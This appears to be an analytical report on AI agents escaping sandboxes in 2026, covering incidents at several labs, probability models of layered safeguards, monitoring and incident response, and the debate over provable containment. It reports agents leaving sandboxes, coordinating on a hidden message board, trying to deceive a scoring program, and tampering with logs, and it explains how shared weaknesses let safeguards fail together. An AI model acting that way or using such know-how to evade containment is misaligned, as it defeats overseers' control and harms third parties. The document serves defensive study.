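By August, some news coverage treated the cases as one kind of accident. CNN's report on Meta, which Willison quotes, called the breach an inadvertent testing error "similar to previously disclosed incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic." The comparison is accurate for Anthropic's three incidents and for one of OpenAI's, in which a model at Irregular attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

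In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had no open internet connection to close. The agents left the sandbox by exploiting flaws that JFrog did not know about. Anthropic contrasted OpenAI's case, which it said involved a "novel vulnerability," with its own, which it called an "open path." *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) also puts the two cases in separate groups.

Poor settings made OpenAI's incident worse. The shared login let separate agents talk to each other, and a privileged container helped them take over Hugging Face's machines. Better settings would have slowed the agents, but OpenAI could have checked every setting in Artifactory and still missed the unknown flaws in Artifactory's code.

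Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action," according to The Star. It is fair to say the action was not sophisticated, at least in the similar cases at Anthropic, where Claude mostly used weak passwords and pages that needed no login. But Meta's incident counts as an escape under the definition used here, because the sandbox should have blocked internet access and did not. The model didn't have to defeat anything to get out, so the incident is much better evidence about the sandbox's builders than about the model's skill.

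An operator who tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run would probably have caught the error at Irregular. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed the same test, because a direct connection was impossible.

### When the task seems impossible

Many of these escapes began with a task that the model could not complete as intended. The clearest evidence comes from ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) have never been solved in OpenAI's tests. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

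Some of that difference may come from how long the agents worked. Agents with impossible tasks tend to work longer, and OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Either way, an operator who gives an agent a broken task and a large budget raises the chance that it will search for a way out.

The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as success. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for a way to deceive it. No such check existed, and they could apparently have passed by submitting the codes on the first day. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the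 agents' search for answers.

Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board beforehand joined the attack anyway. They expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help one another. Wijk and colleagues caution that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and that its summaries may have been too charitable.

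Training may have taught the models to respond this way. OpenAI found that some training tasks were also impossible to complete as intended, and that models sometimes earned a reward for getting around the obstacle. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges and used them to change the time. This kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI did this analysis itself, and the outside investigators did not examine training.

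Similar behavior appears in other companies' models. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to a real one. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a later OpenAI model whose approved route to the network broke down. The model wrote its own networking software and probed Amazon's cloud services to try to reach the internet.

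Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, offered a more worrying explanation soon after the Hugging Face attack. He suggested that the model had escaped before it had any plan for using the internet, because freedom helps a system pursue whatever goals it has (*When the sandbox isn't safe*). The transcripts released since then fit a narrower explanation, that agents left their sandboxes to get particular files or information for their tasks. Alibaba's case is harder to explain that way, because mining cryptocurrency has no obvious connection to an assigned task.

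For containment, the motive may matter less than how easily the behavior appears. An impossible task raises *t*, the chance in the earlier model that an agent tries to escape. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that ordinary product instructions and tools can make such attacks more than a hundred times less frequent. An estimate of *t* from solvable tasks with careful instructions could therefore be far too low for an agent whose tools have just stopped working.

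### Why there is no escape rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of runs, which most developers have not published. Anthropic has published its total of 141,006. Claude broke into a real organization in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, but this figure would not count a run in which Claude reached the internet and did no harm. The 141,006 runs were also not escape attempts, since Claude believed that it had no internet access and that every system it could reach was part of the exercise.

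If the UK institute's 19 instances each came from a separate attempt, they occurred in about 16 percent of its 122 attempts, which is more than 3,600 times Anthropic's figure. The gap mostly reflects different tests and definitions, and the institute's figure doesn't measure escapes.

Wijk and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 of the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 1 to 6 percent of the agents therefore used the board. But the agents were not independent, because one that had found a way out could tell the others.

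Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 0.1 percent chance of finding an escape on its own. The operator should expect about one escape if the agents can't communicate. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one agent finds a route, and if the agents can communicate, all thousand may then use it. An escape rate measured on isolated agents would therefore badly underestimate the danger when agents can communicate through a shared package service.

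Agents can also use what other companies' agents have found. OpenAI has disclosed that during the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another developer's agent had left in public view.

The list of known cases depends heavily on who looked and who chose to publish. Google knew about Gemini's three intrusions in July but confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper asked. It considered them too harmless to announce. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public package service, in May. They also discovered that agents had spent weeks exchanging messages on public wikis, a case Willison includes in his list. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents since July, according to Kahn.

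Victims are not a reliable source either. Claude broke into three organizations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed. Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI's announcement, although the earliest had happened in April, so a lack of reports from a company may mean only that it hasn't checked its records.

Counting cases can also overstate the number of failures when several share a cause. Four developers had incidents in tests run by Irregular, and at least three of them involved an internet connection that should have been closed. Counting by company gives four escapes, but they may all stem from one error. The public record is therefore enough to set a minimum number of escapes and list how they happened, but not to estimate the chance that the next agent will get out.

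## How much protection do extra layers add?

Adding a second safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time can make an escape a hundred times less likely if the two safeguards fail independently. The benefit shrinks the more often both fail for the same reason, and it disappears if the second always fails when the first does. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have studied this problem for decades, and much of what they learned applies to sandboxes. The main difference is that a sandbox may face an attacker who looks for weaknesses the safeguards share, as well as accidental failures.

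### Small risks over many runs

Suppose an AI agent has a one in 100,000 chance, *p*, of escaping during a single run. (This probability and the others below are illustrative unless they come from a named study or incident.) If the runs are independent, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one escape over 10,000 runs and about a 63 percent chance over 100,000. To keep the risk over 10,000 runs below 1 percent, an operator would need a sandbox that fails no more than about once in a million runs.

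Real runs usually take place in copies of the same sandbox, so they are not independent. An average risk of one in 100,000 could also mean that the sandbox has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that lets 1 percent of runs escape. In that case, the chance of any escape in 10,000 runs is only about 0.1 percent, but an operator whose sandbox has the flaw should expect about a hundred escapes. Using one design everywhere therefore leaves the average number of escapes unchanged, but makes it less likely that any occur and means that many more occur if the design is flawed.

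### The beta-factor model

Suppose an agent has to get past two safeguards, such as a container and the virtual machine around it, and each fails in 1 percent of attempts. If they fail independently, both fail in one attempt in 10,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion attempts if they were independent. If they always failed under the same conditions, they would fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

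Most real safeguards fall somewhere in between. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s, describes this with one number. It splits a safeguard's chance of failure, *Q*, into two parts:

*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*

The first part covers failures that affect one safeguard alone. The second covers common-cause failures, which the model assumes will disable every safeguard in the group. The chance that two safeguards fail together is then

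β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

If *Q* is 1 percent and β is 10 percent, common causes contribute 0.1 percent and coincidence adds about 0.008 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind barely helps:

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 10% of failures have a shared cause |
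|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

The risk never falls below β*Q*, however many safeguards the operator adds. But reducing β from 10 to 5 percent would cut the risk with two safeguards almost in half, to 0.059 percent. Removing something that two layers share can therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third layer that shares it too.

A weak second layer that fails for unrelated reasons can add as much protection as a strong one that is similar to the first. If the first layer fails 1 percent of the time and an unrelated second layer fails 10 percent of the time, both fail in 0.1 percent of attempts. That is slightly less often than two similar layers fail together when each fails 1 percent of the time. Dung and Mai think the same applies to AI safety research, where a method with unusual weaknesses is often more useful than a more reliable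 one that fails when the others do.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses a more detailed model, which can also represent a cause that disables two of three parts. Its handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), still describes the beta-factor model as useful when data are scarce, as they are for sandboxes.

The handbook also gives some evidence that separation helps. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, only about 10 percent involved similar parts in different reactor units. The true share may be higher, because the database records failures unit by unit, which makes a shared cause across units harder to spot.

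Different designs can still share a part. In 1998, two kinds of backup water pump failed at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. An electric motor drove one and a turbine drove the other, but both failures involved the packing that seals a pump. Similarly, QEMU and Firecracker have very different code, but both usually depend on KVM.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

An operator might hope to avoid shared failures by using safeguards that different people built. Some engineers proposed a similar approach for critical software, in which several teams would write the same program separately and the computer would accept the answer most of the programs gave. The expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently of each other.

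Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

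The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. One involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students remembered that they do when the angle between them is zero, but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes, so a shared teacher is an unlikely explanation. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone, since the students gave similar answers when asked what had caused them trouble.

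The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method was useless. Some of the method's supporters criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents running on models from several companies wrote the 48 working programs it collected, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with a predicted 115. Many of the agents made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

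Combining programs still helped. Across all possible groups of three, taking the majority answer reduced average failures per million tests from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while no group of three failed more than 419. But at least one group in twenty failed exactly 419, probably because two or more of its programs made the same mistake. Voting removed unusual errors but not common ones, much as the beta-factor model would predict.

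These numbers don't transfer directly to sandboxes, where one working layer is enough to stop an escape. The tests also used random inputs, which caused a shared failure only 1,255 times in a million, but an attacker who has found one such input can use it every time.

Sandbox developers repeat one another's mistakes. After the ForumTroll attacks on Chrome, for example, Firefox's developers found a related flaw in their own browser. But an exploit for one product rarely works unchanged on another, so using two different products makes an attack harder even when their developers made similar mistakes.

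Testing whether two layers are independent is much harder than testing either layer. By the formula for failed attempts given earlier, about 300 failed escape attempts would show that one layer holds at least 99 percent of the time. Showing that two layers together fail less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 failed attempts against the pair. An operator who instead multiplies the two layers' separate test results assumes independence without checking it. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

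AI adds another way for safeguards to share weaknesses. A company may use one model to write its sandbox software, review the code and test the result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that flaws the model tends to miss could then get past all three steps, and that layered defences depend on independence between layers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports tests without an adaptive attacker in which two AI checkers each missed about 10 percent of dangerous actions. Both checkers missed the same action 5 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 1 percent expected if they had failed independently. An AI checker and a set of fixed rules did fail almost independently.

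However, a tester similar to the sandboxed model can be useful, because it will probably find many of the flaws the sandboxed model would find. OpenAI, for example, plans to use its own models to search its research systems for weaknesses. A similar model is less likely to find flaws that only a different or more capable model could exploit.

### What the layers of a sandbox share

Nuclear engineers estimate β from records of past failures. Nobody has comparable records for sandboxes, and an estimate based on them would probably be too low, because an attacker can target the parts that the layers share. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's systems in July 2026 exploited several such parts.

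The most obvious shared part is the kernel, which enforces the container's restrictions and may also run the host's firewall and monitoring software. An agent that takes over the kernel may be able to switch off all three. A firewall on a separate machine would keep working. OpenAI now requires two separate network controls around high-risk agents, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also adding restrictions to stop a compromised system from changing its own network limits.

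Credentials can connect otherwise unrelated layers. After escaping from a container on July 19, the agents gained access to the accounts that managed OpenAI's cloud systems. They used it to create new public connections, which may have exposed part of the company's internal network to the internet. The stolen credentials let the agents change the network itself, so they did not have to break through its controls.

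Artifactory, the package service that gave the agents internet access and a message board, also supplied the images from which OpenAI's systems started new containers. The agents replaced a trusted image with one of their own. Any system that later started a container from that image could have run the agents' code automatically, although OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A flaw in one service therefore threatened both the network limits and the software inside other sandboxes.

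Layers can also fail together because of human error. One administrator may set up the sandbox, the firewall and the monitoring, and make the same wrong assumption about all three. Anthropic believed that its models had no internet access in Irregular's test environment, so it probably saw little need for safeguards against attacks on real websites.

A shared patch schedule can leave several layers open at once. Suppose two layers each have a published but unpatched flaw on 10 percent of days. If those days are independent, both layers are open on 1 percent of days, or about four days a year. If the operator installs all updates on the same day each month, the unpatched days will tend to overlap, and both layers could be open for as many as 36 days a year. Staggering the updates would reduce the overlap, but installing them sooner is better because it also shortens the time each layer is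 open.

### Attackers that keep their progress

Even independent layers can give much less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because an attacker that gets past one layer doesn't have to start again each time it fails at the next. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of getting past each of two independent layers in any attempt. If it has to get past both in a single attempt, it will need 10,000 attempts on average. If it can break the first layer and keep that access while it works on the second, it will need about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in total.

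The difference is just as large for a fixed number of attempts. An agent that starts over on each attempt has about a 9.5 percent chance of escaping within 1,000 attempts, while one that keeps its progress has more than a 99.9 percent chance. For the agent that keeps its progress, the second layer doubles the work of escaping instead of multiplying it by a hundred.

Agents can also keep progress by sharing it. After one agent on the message board in July discovered a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, several others reproduced it. The agents were in separate sandboxes (Greenblatt, 2026), which should have forced each to start from scratch.

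An operator can take away much of this advantage by deleting everything an agent has written after each run, giving each agent its own login, and changing any password an agent may have seen. These measures would not remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI shut down the first message board in early July, but agents built another within days by a different method. The model behind those agents had been in training while agents were using the first board. OpenAI found that the model's training had rewarded unauthorized cooperation in rare cases, and thinks this probably made it easier for the agents to think of a message board.

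### How detection differs from another wall

An extra isolation layer makes each escape attempt less likely to succeed. Detection can stop further attempts and limit how long an escaped agent can do harm.

Suppose that each attempt to escape succeeds with probability *s*, and that each failed attempt leads the operator to stop the agent for good with probability *d*. The chance that the agent ever escapes is

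*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

Without detection, an agent with a 1 percent chance of escaping per attempt will eventually get out if it keeps trying. Its chance of ever escaping falls to about 5 percent if a fifth of its failures lead to a permanent shutdown, but only to about 34 percent if one failure in fifty does. Detection reduces the risk this much only if the operator stops every copy of the model that is attacking the same boundary.

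After an escape, the outcome depends on whether responders stop the agent before it finishes its attack. Nuclear regulators include repair time when they measure how long a broken part leaves a plant exposed. For a sandbox, the equivalent period lasts until someone has stopped the agent and closed its way out. The agents needed almost 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. If responders take four hours on average to stop an attack, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, an attack that needs 13 hours has about a 4 percent chance of finishing. If they take 24 hours on average, the chance is about 58 percent.

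Even a one-hour response is too slow to stop an agent that finds a password and sends it out within seconds. Responders then have to disable the password as well as stop the agent. Detection is therefore most useful when an escaped agent still needs many steps to reach anything valuable.

A monitor's protection also depends on people acting on its alerts. In June, OpenAI's staff let the flagged run continue. If a monitor detects 90 percent of escapes and responders act on half of its alerts, only 45 percent of escapes are stopped.

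Staff may get used to dismissing alerts, including real ones, because most alerts are false. If one run in 100,000 ends in an escape and the monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000, staff will see about a hundred false alarms for every real escape.

OpenAI tries to correct for this in its new rules by making a pause the default. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has not yet published how often it meets these targets. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for.

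Monitoring can also fail together with the boundary it watches. If the monitor runs on the host, an agent that takes over the host could switch off the monitor or alter its records. The operator should therefore send the records to a separate machine that the host cannot control. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one leading laboratory's monitoring of its own agents, so operators cannot assume every escape will trigger an alert.

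## Should AI containment rely on a boundary or assume escape?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust." Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can keep a very capable AI under control only by proving mathematically what it cannot do. A proof can establish what code in a sandbox can access, but few sandboxes in use have such a proof, and even those that do must let something through. Most operators should therefore plan for an escape. How much they should prepare depends on what the model can do and what it could reach if it got out.

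Researchers were planning for imperfect sandboxes well before AI agents could attack them. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, wanted a safe place to test AI systems as capable as people. They divided the problem into seven parts:

- describing the threat
- balancing security against usability
- choosing the isolation mechanisms
- deciding what information to keep from the AI
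- stopping it from manipulating people
- setting tripwires that detect misbehavior
- making sure that one failure does not bring down the whole system

They searched the public register of flaws and found critical flaws from the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at. They therefore proposed combining several dissimilar sandboxes with intrusion detection. They saw containment as a tool for testing and developing safer AI, and did not expect it to work as a long-term solution.

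Babcock and colleagues also warned that disconnecting a machine from the internet does not protect the test itself, because an AI could still tamper with the results or the monitoring. OpenAI reports that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs during the July 2026 tests, but it found no attempt that changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

### The case for a guarantee

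Tegmark and Omohundro point out that even a superhuman AI can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program and a proof that the program is safe. People would have to trust only the definition of "safe" and the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. Secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof.

They also argue that this is the only reliable approach. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This is a good reason to distrust a boundary that merely has a clean record. But an unverified boundary may still be secure, because a proof may exist that nobody has found.

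Critics object that proofs are about mathematical models, while harm happens in the physical world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified its landing software against internal errors, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. By one estimate, perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the failure risk on Mars missions. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof, someone still has to show that the mathematical model matches reality.

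These objections are strongest against Tegmark and Omohundro's more ambitious proposals, such as DNA-making machines that require a proof of safety before they operate. Nobody can yet model the human body well enough to prove that a new piece of DNA is harmless. Containment needs much less, because whether a program can write to another program's memory is a question about a computer and can be answered without defining harm to people.

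Omohundro argued in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter replied that a proof might show that a program does what its author wants, but not that it is harmless to everything it contacts. A series of ordinary-looking requests could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, and the proof would have to cover the server's code to rule that out. Two years later, OpenAI's agents did much the same to Artifactory, the package service.

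Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, offer a guarantee designed for AI agents. They verified PocketFlow, a small agent framework, which is the software that turns a model's output into actions. Their proof assumes nothing about the model, which may choose any action from a fixed set, in any order. Let *s* be the framework's state, *a* the model's action, *e* the resulting effect on the outside world and *s*′ the next state. The proof establishes that the safety policy Π holds at every step *i*, for every possible sequence of actions:

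Π(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*, *eᵢ*, *sᵢ*₊₁)

If the model outputs a request for a forbidden action, the framework produces no outside effect. The guarantee would also hold for a far more capable model, but only if every outside effect goes through the framework. A customer service agent that can only look up orders and issue small refunds might meet that condition. A coding agent usually doesn't, because the programs it runs can open files or contact servers directly. Moon and Varshney exclude flaws in the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware from the guarantee, and recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox.

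### Designs that withhold a capability

An operator can also prevent an attack by withholding something the attack needs. An agent that never receives a password can't leak it, whatever flaws the sandbox has.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building such limits into hardware. A chip could stop working outside a certain location, or block a program after its expiry date. It could also require a steady supply of digital tokens. If the tokens expired quickly, their issuer could shut down every AI that depended on them by cutting off the supply.

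Such a switch could be useful even after an escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models generating those commands were still running on hardware OpenAI controlled. Cutting off that hardware would have stopped new commands, although programs the agents had already started might have kept running.

These designs work only on hardware that enforces them. A model copied to an ordinary computer would need no tokens, so Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard for powerful hardware. Someone also has to notice the problem before cutting off the supply. Operators tend to restore capabilities when the work requires them, as OpenAI did when it gave its agents access to Artifactory.

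### Does computability theory rule out containment?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always predict whether another program will eventually stop or run forever.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program would harm people. If one could, we could take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program would reach its harmful step only if *T* stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine that for every program and input.

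The proof is sound, but a sandbox doesn't need a perfect harm checker. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A sandbox may block harmless actions too. A computer with no network connection can't send any email, harmful or harmless, so its operator doesn't have to predict which kind the program would send. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a boundary is possible, because their proof requires that *T* can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation.

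The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge raised another objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Turing's result rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

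Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is a weak answer for coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs. A better answer is that the proof can be about the sandbox. The seL4 proof, for example, covers whatever program runs on the kernel, without predicting what that program will do.

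The theorem matters more when something has to leave the sandbox, such as a finished program from a coding agent, because no automatic checker can correctly sort every possible program into safe and harmful. An operator can reject everything the checker fails to verify, but will then lose some good work. Otherwise the operator must accept some errors, though Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods might make the error rate very small. In an earlier version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they noted that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, but doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

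Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct AI behavior face similar fundamental limits. These limits are a bigger problem for making an AI behave well everywhere than for restricting which memory and connections it can use.

### What a boundary buys

Many security engineers want a boundary that costs more to break than most attackers will pay, and don't expect a guarantee that it will hold. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker pays *c*/*p* on average for each escape, and has no reason to try if an escape is worth less than that. Boundaries like this protect most cloud customers and web users reasonably well. They also slow attacks down, which gives a monitor a much better chance of catching them. In Dinaburg's tests, updates and fewer features lengthened the agent's attack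 from about an hour to roughly 12 hours.

This reasoning doesn't hold when the attacker is the operator's own agent, because the operator pays for its attempts. The operator can limit the budget, but the limit has to apply to all runs together. Suppose each attempt costs $35 and has a 1 percent chance of success, so that an escape costs $3,500 on average. A limit of $70 per run allows two attempts, which gives about a 2 percent chance of escape. Across a thousand runs, the operator should expect about 20 escapes.

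The weakest boundaries are also often on computers that hold people's personal files. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest AI providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while many open-source agents and tools on developers' own computers use ordinary Docker containers because they are fast and work with existing software.

### The case for assuming escape

Dinaburg advises operators to treat capable agents as an "advanced persistent threat", security professionals' term for skilled attackers who keep trying over a long period. Schneier linked to Dinaburg's results in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) with the comment "It won't work".

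The best argument for assuming escape is that operators can usually judge the possible damage better than the chance of an escape. The expected loss is the chance of an escape multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose an operator has $10 million at risk and believes the chance of an escape is 0.1 percent. The operator would estimate an expected loss of $10,000. If a flaw makes the true chance 10 percent, the expected loss is $1 million, and the operator may not discover the flaw for years.

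A stronger boundary that reduced the true chance of escape from 10 percent to 1 percent would still leave an expected loss of $100,000. If the operator instead removed enough passwords and valuable data to limit the damage from an escape to $50,000, the expected loss could not exceed that amount even if an escape were certain. Operators can list the passwords on a machine but not its undiscovered flaws. Estimates of the damage can also be wrong, especially if an escaped agent can reach the internet. For example, an inventory of OpenAI's own systems would not have included Hugging Face's servers.

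The main objection to assuming escape is that an operator has to rely on some safeguard. If the container is expected to fail, the operator must rely on something else, such as a firewall, and an operator who expected every safeguard to fail would not run the model at all. Shutting down an agent also does not undo the harm if it has already published stolen data or copied its own model to an outside computer. The boundary therefore still matters when operators assume escape. In practice, assuming escape means assuming that any one safeguard may fail and checking that the others would still prevent the worst outcomes.

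Some of Schneier's readers thought Dinaburg's sandbox was too permissive to count as a sandbox. One doubted that the agent would have got far without downloading security research. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the agent did download code and research papers while it worked, so cutting off its internet access would probably have slowed it down.

### What assuming escape requires

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that containers alone are not a strong security boundary. OpenAI acted on the same conclusion on July 20, 2026, when it began requiring a microVM for every job in the research service where the incident started. It also initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from those jobs, and later removed Artifactory from the service. Its new design allows for an agent taking over a whole machine through a previously unknown flaw.

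The first requirement is that an agent's machine hold no data or passwords that its task doesn't need, and that any passwords it does need expire soon. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of security for coding agents, describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent temporary permissions and withdraws them as soon as the agent finishes each part of a task. Dinaburg also recommends limiting how long agents can run and giving each one a fresh environment.

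Operators should permit few channels and examine what each one can do. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents had two indirect routes to the internet, Artifactory and, for some agents, a web cache, which is a service for reading internet content under central controls. Agents used the cache to create a small relay program on Hugging Face's site with someone else's exposed login, then sent a Google search through the relay. OpenAI now bars high-risk agents from reaching the internet through any other service, except for cached content that a task requires. Copies saved in advance are safer than live requests, because a live request can also carry data out.

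The network limits have to hold even if the agent's machine is compromised, so something outside that machine should enforce them. Operators also need fast updates. Dinaburg used to prefer an older, more stable version of Linux, but now considers a version that delivers fixes quickly to be a requirement.

Alerts work best when ordinary activity rarely triggers them, because staff then have fewer false alarms to sort through. OpenAI is adding decoys, which can be as simple as a fake password that no legitimate task would use, so any attempt to use it deserves attention. OpenAI is also installing automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls still work. Regular testing matters because a routine change to one system can create a vulnerability in another.

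Stopping a large group of agents can be hard. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the research model and related models. Six days later, they found and stopped another version of the model that was still running. OpenAI is now building tools to halt all jobs of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. It should also rehearse using these tools, because an untested shutdown tool may fail when responders need it.

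### The cost to useful work

Security measures can make agents slower and less useful, but the extra computing they require is often modest. The survey describes IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's add-on tools apart and slows most tested requests by less than 30 percent. Another system, DeltaBox, can save or restore an agent's environment in a few thousandths of a second.

Lost access is usually a bigger drawback. An agent without the internet can't look up documentation or install a new library, so someone has to prepare these in advance. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would disable an important protection if a sandbox was inconvenient. Asking a person to approve every action has a similar problem. A study of 290 public reports of agent misuse, which the survey summarizes, found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and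 constantly approving its actions. Many will probably choose unrestricted access.

Restrictions can also provoke escape attempts by making tasks impossible, as they did at OpenAI. An operator who removes a service should also remove the tasks that depend on it, or give the agent a way to report that it can't continue.

### A coding assistant and a model tested for hacking

A coding assistant will rarely try to break out of its sandbox, because it normally runs with its developer's safeguards on and its user wants ordinary work done. The more likely dangers are mistakes, hostile instructions hidden in a project, and helpful actions that nobody requested. The survey cites a study in which agents took such unrequested actions in up to 17.1 percent of cases. None of these problems requires an escape. For example, an assistant with permission to publish code can leak a password by publishing it.

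Many users try to control these risks with a list of forbidden commands, but this protection is weak because the same action can usually be written in many ways. Researchers tested 1,709 such lists and found that between 69 and 98.6 percent were fragile, depending on the type of workaround.

The assistant's own software can also fail. At the Pwn2Own contest in May 2026, contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three widely used coding assistants. The rules required the attacks to work during ordinary use, without unsafe settings.

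For this kind of work, a carefully configured sandbox is a reasonable main defense if the assistant can reach only one project and a few replaceable passwords. Saved copies make most mistakes easy to undo. OpenAI also offers a Codex feature in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. In early experiments, this feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs that OpenAI tested.

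A cyber-capable model without safeguards is a very different case. Its task is to attack software, its developer has removed the filters that would normally stop it, and the test may give it a large budget. The developer should expect escape attempts and assume that some will succeed. Such tests can also tolerate much tighter limits, because the developer can usually copy the target software into the sandbox beforehand. The two cases might therefore call for these measures:

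| Measure | Coding assistant | Cyber-capable model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Container with tight settings, or a microVM for untrusted projects | MicroVM on machines that do nothing else |
| Data and passwords | One project and short-lived passwords | Nothing of value |
| Network | Approved sites only | None, with local copies of whatever the test needs |
| Shared services | Only those the project needs | None that agents can write to |
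| Human approval | For actions outside the project | Before the test starts |
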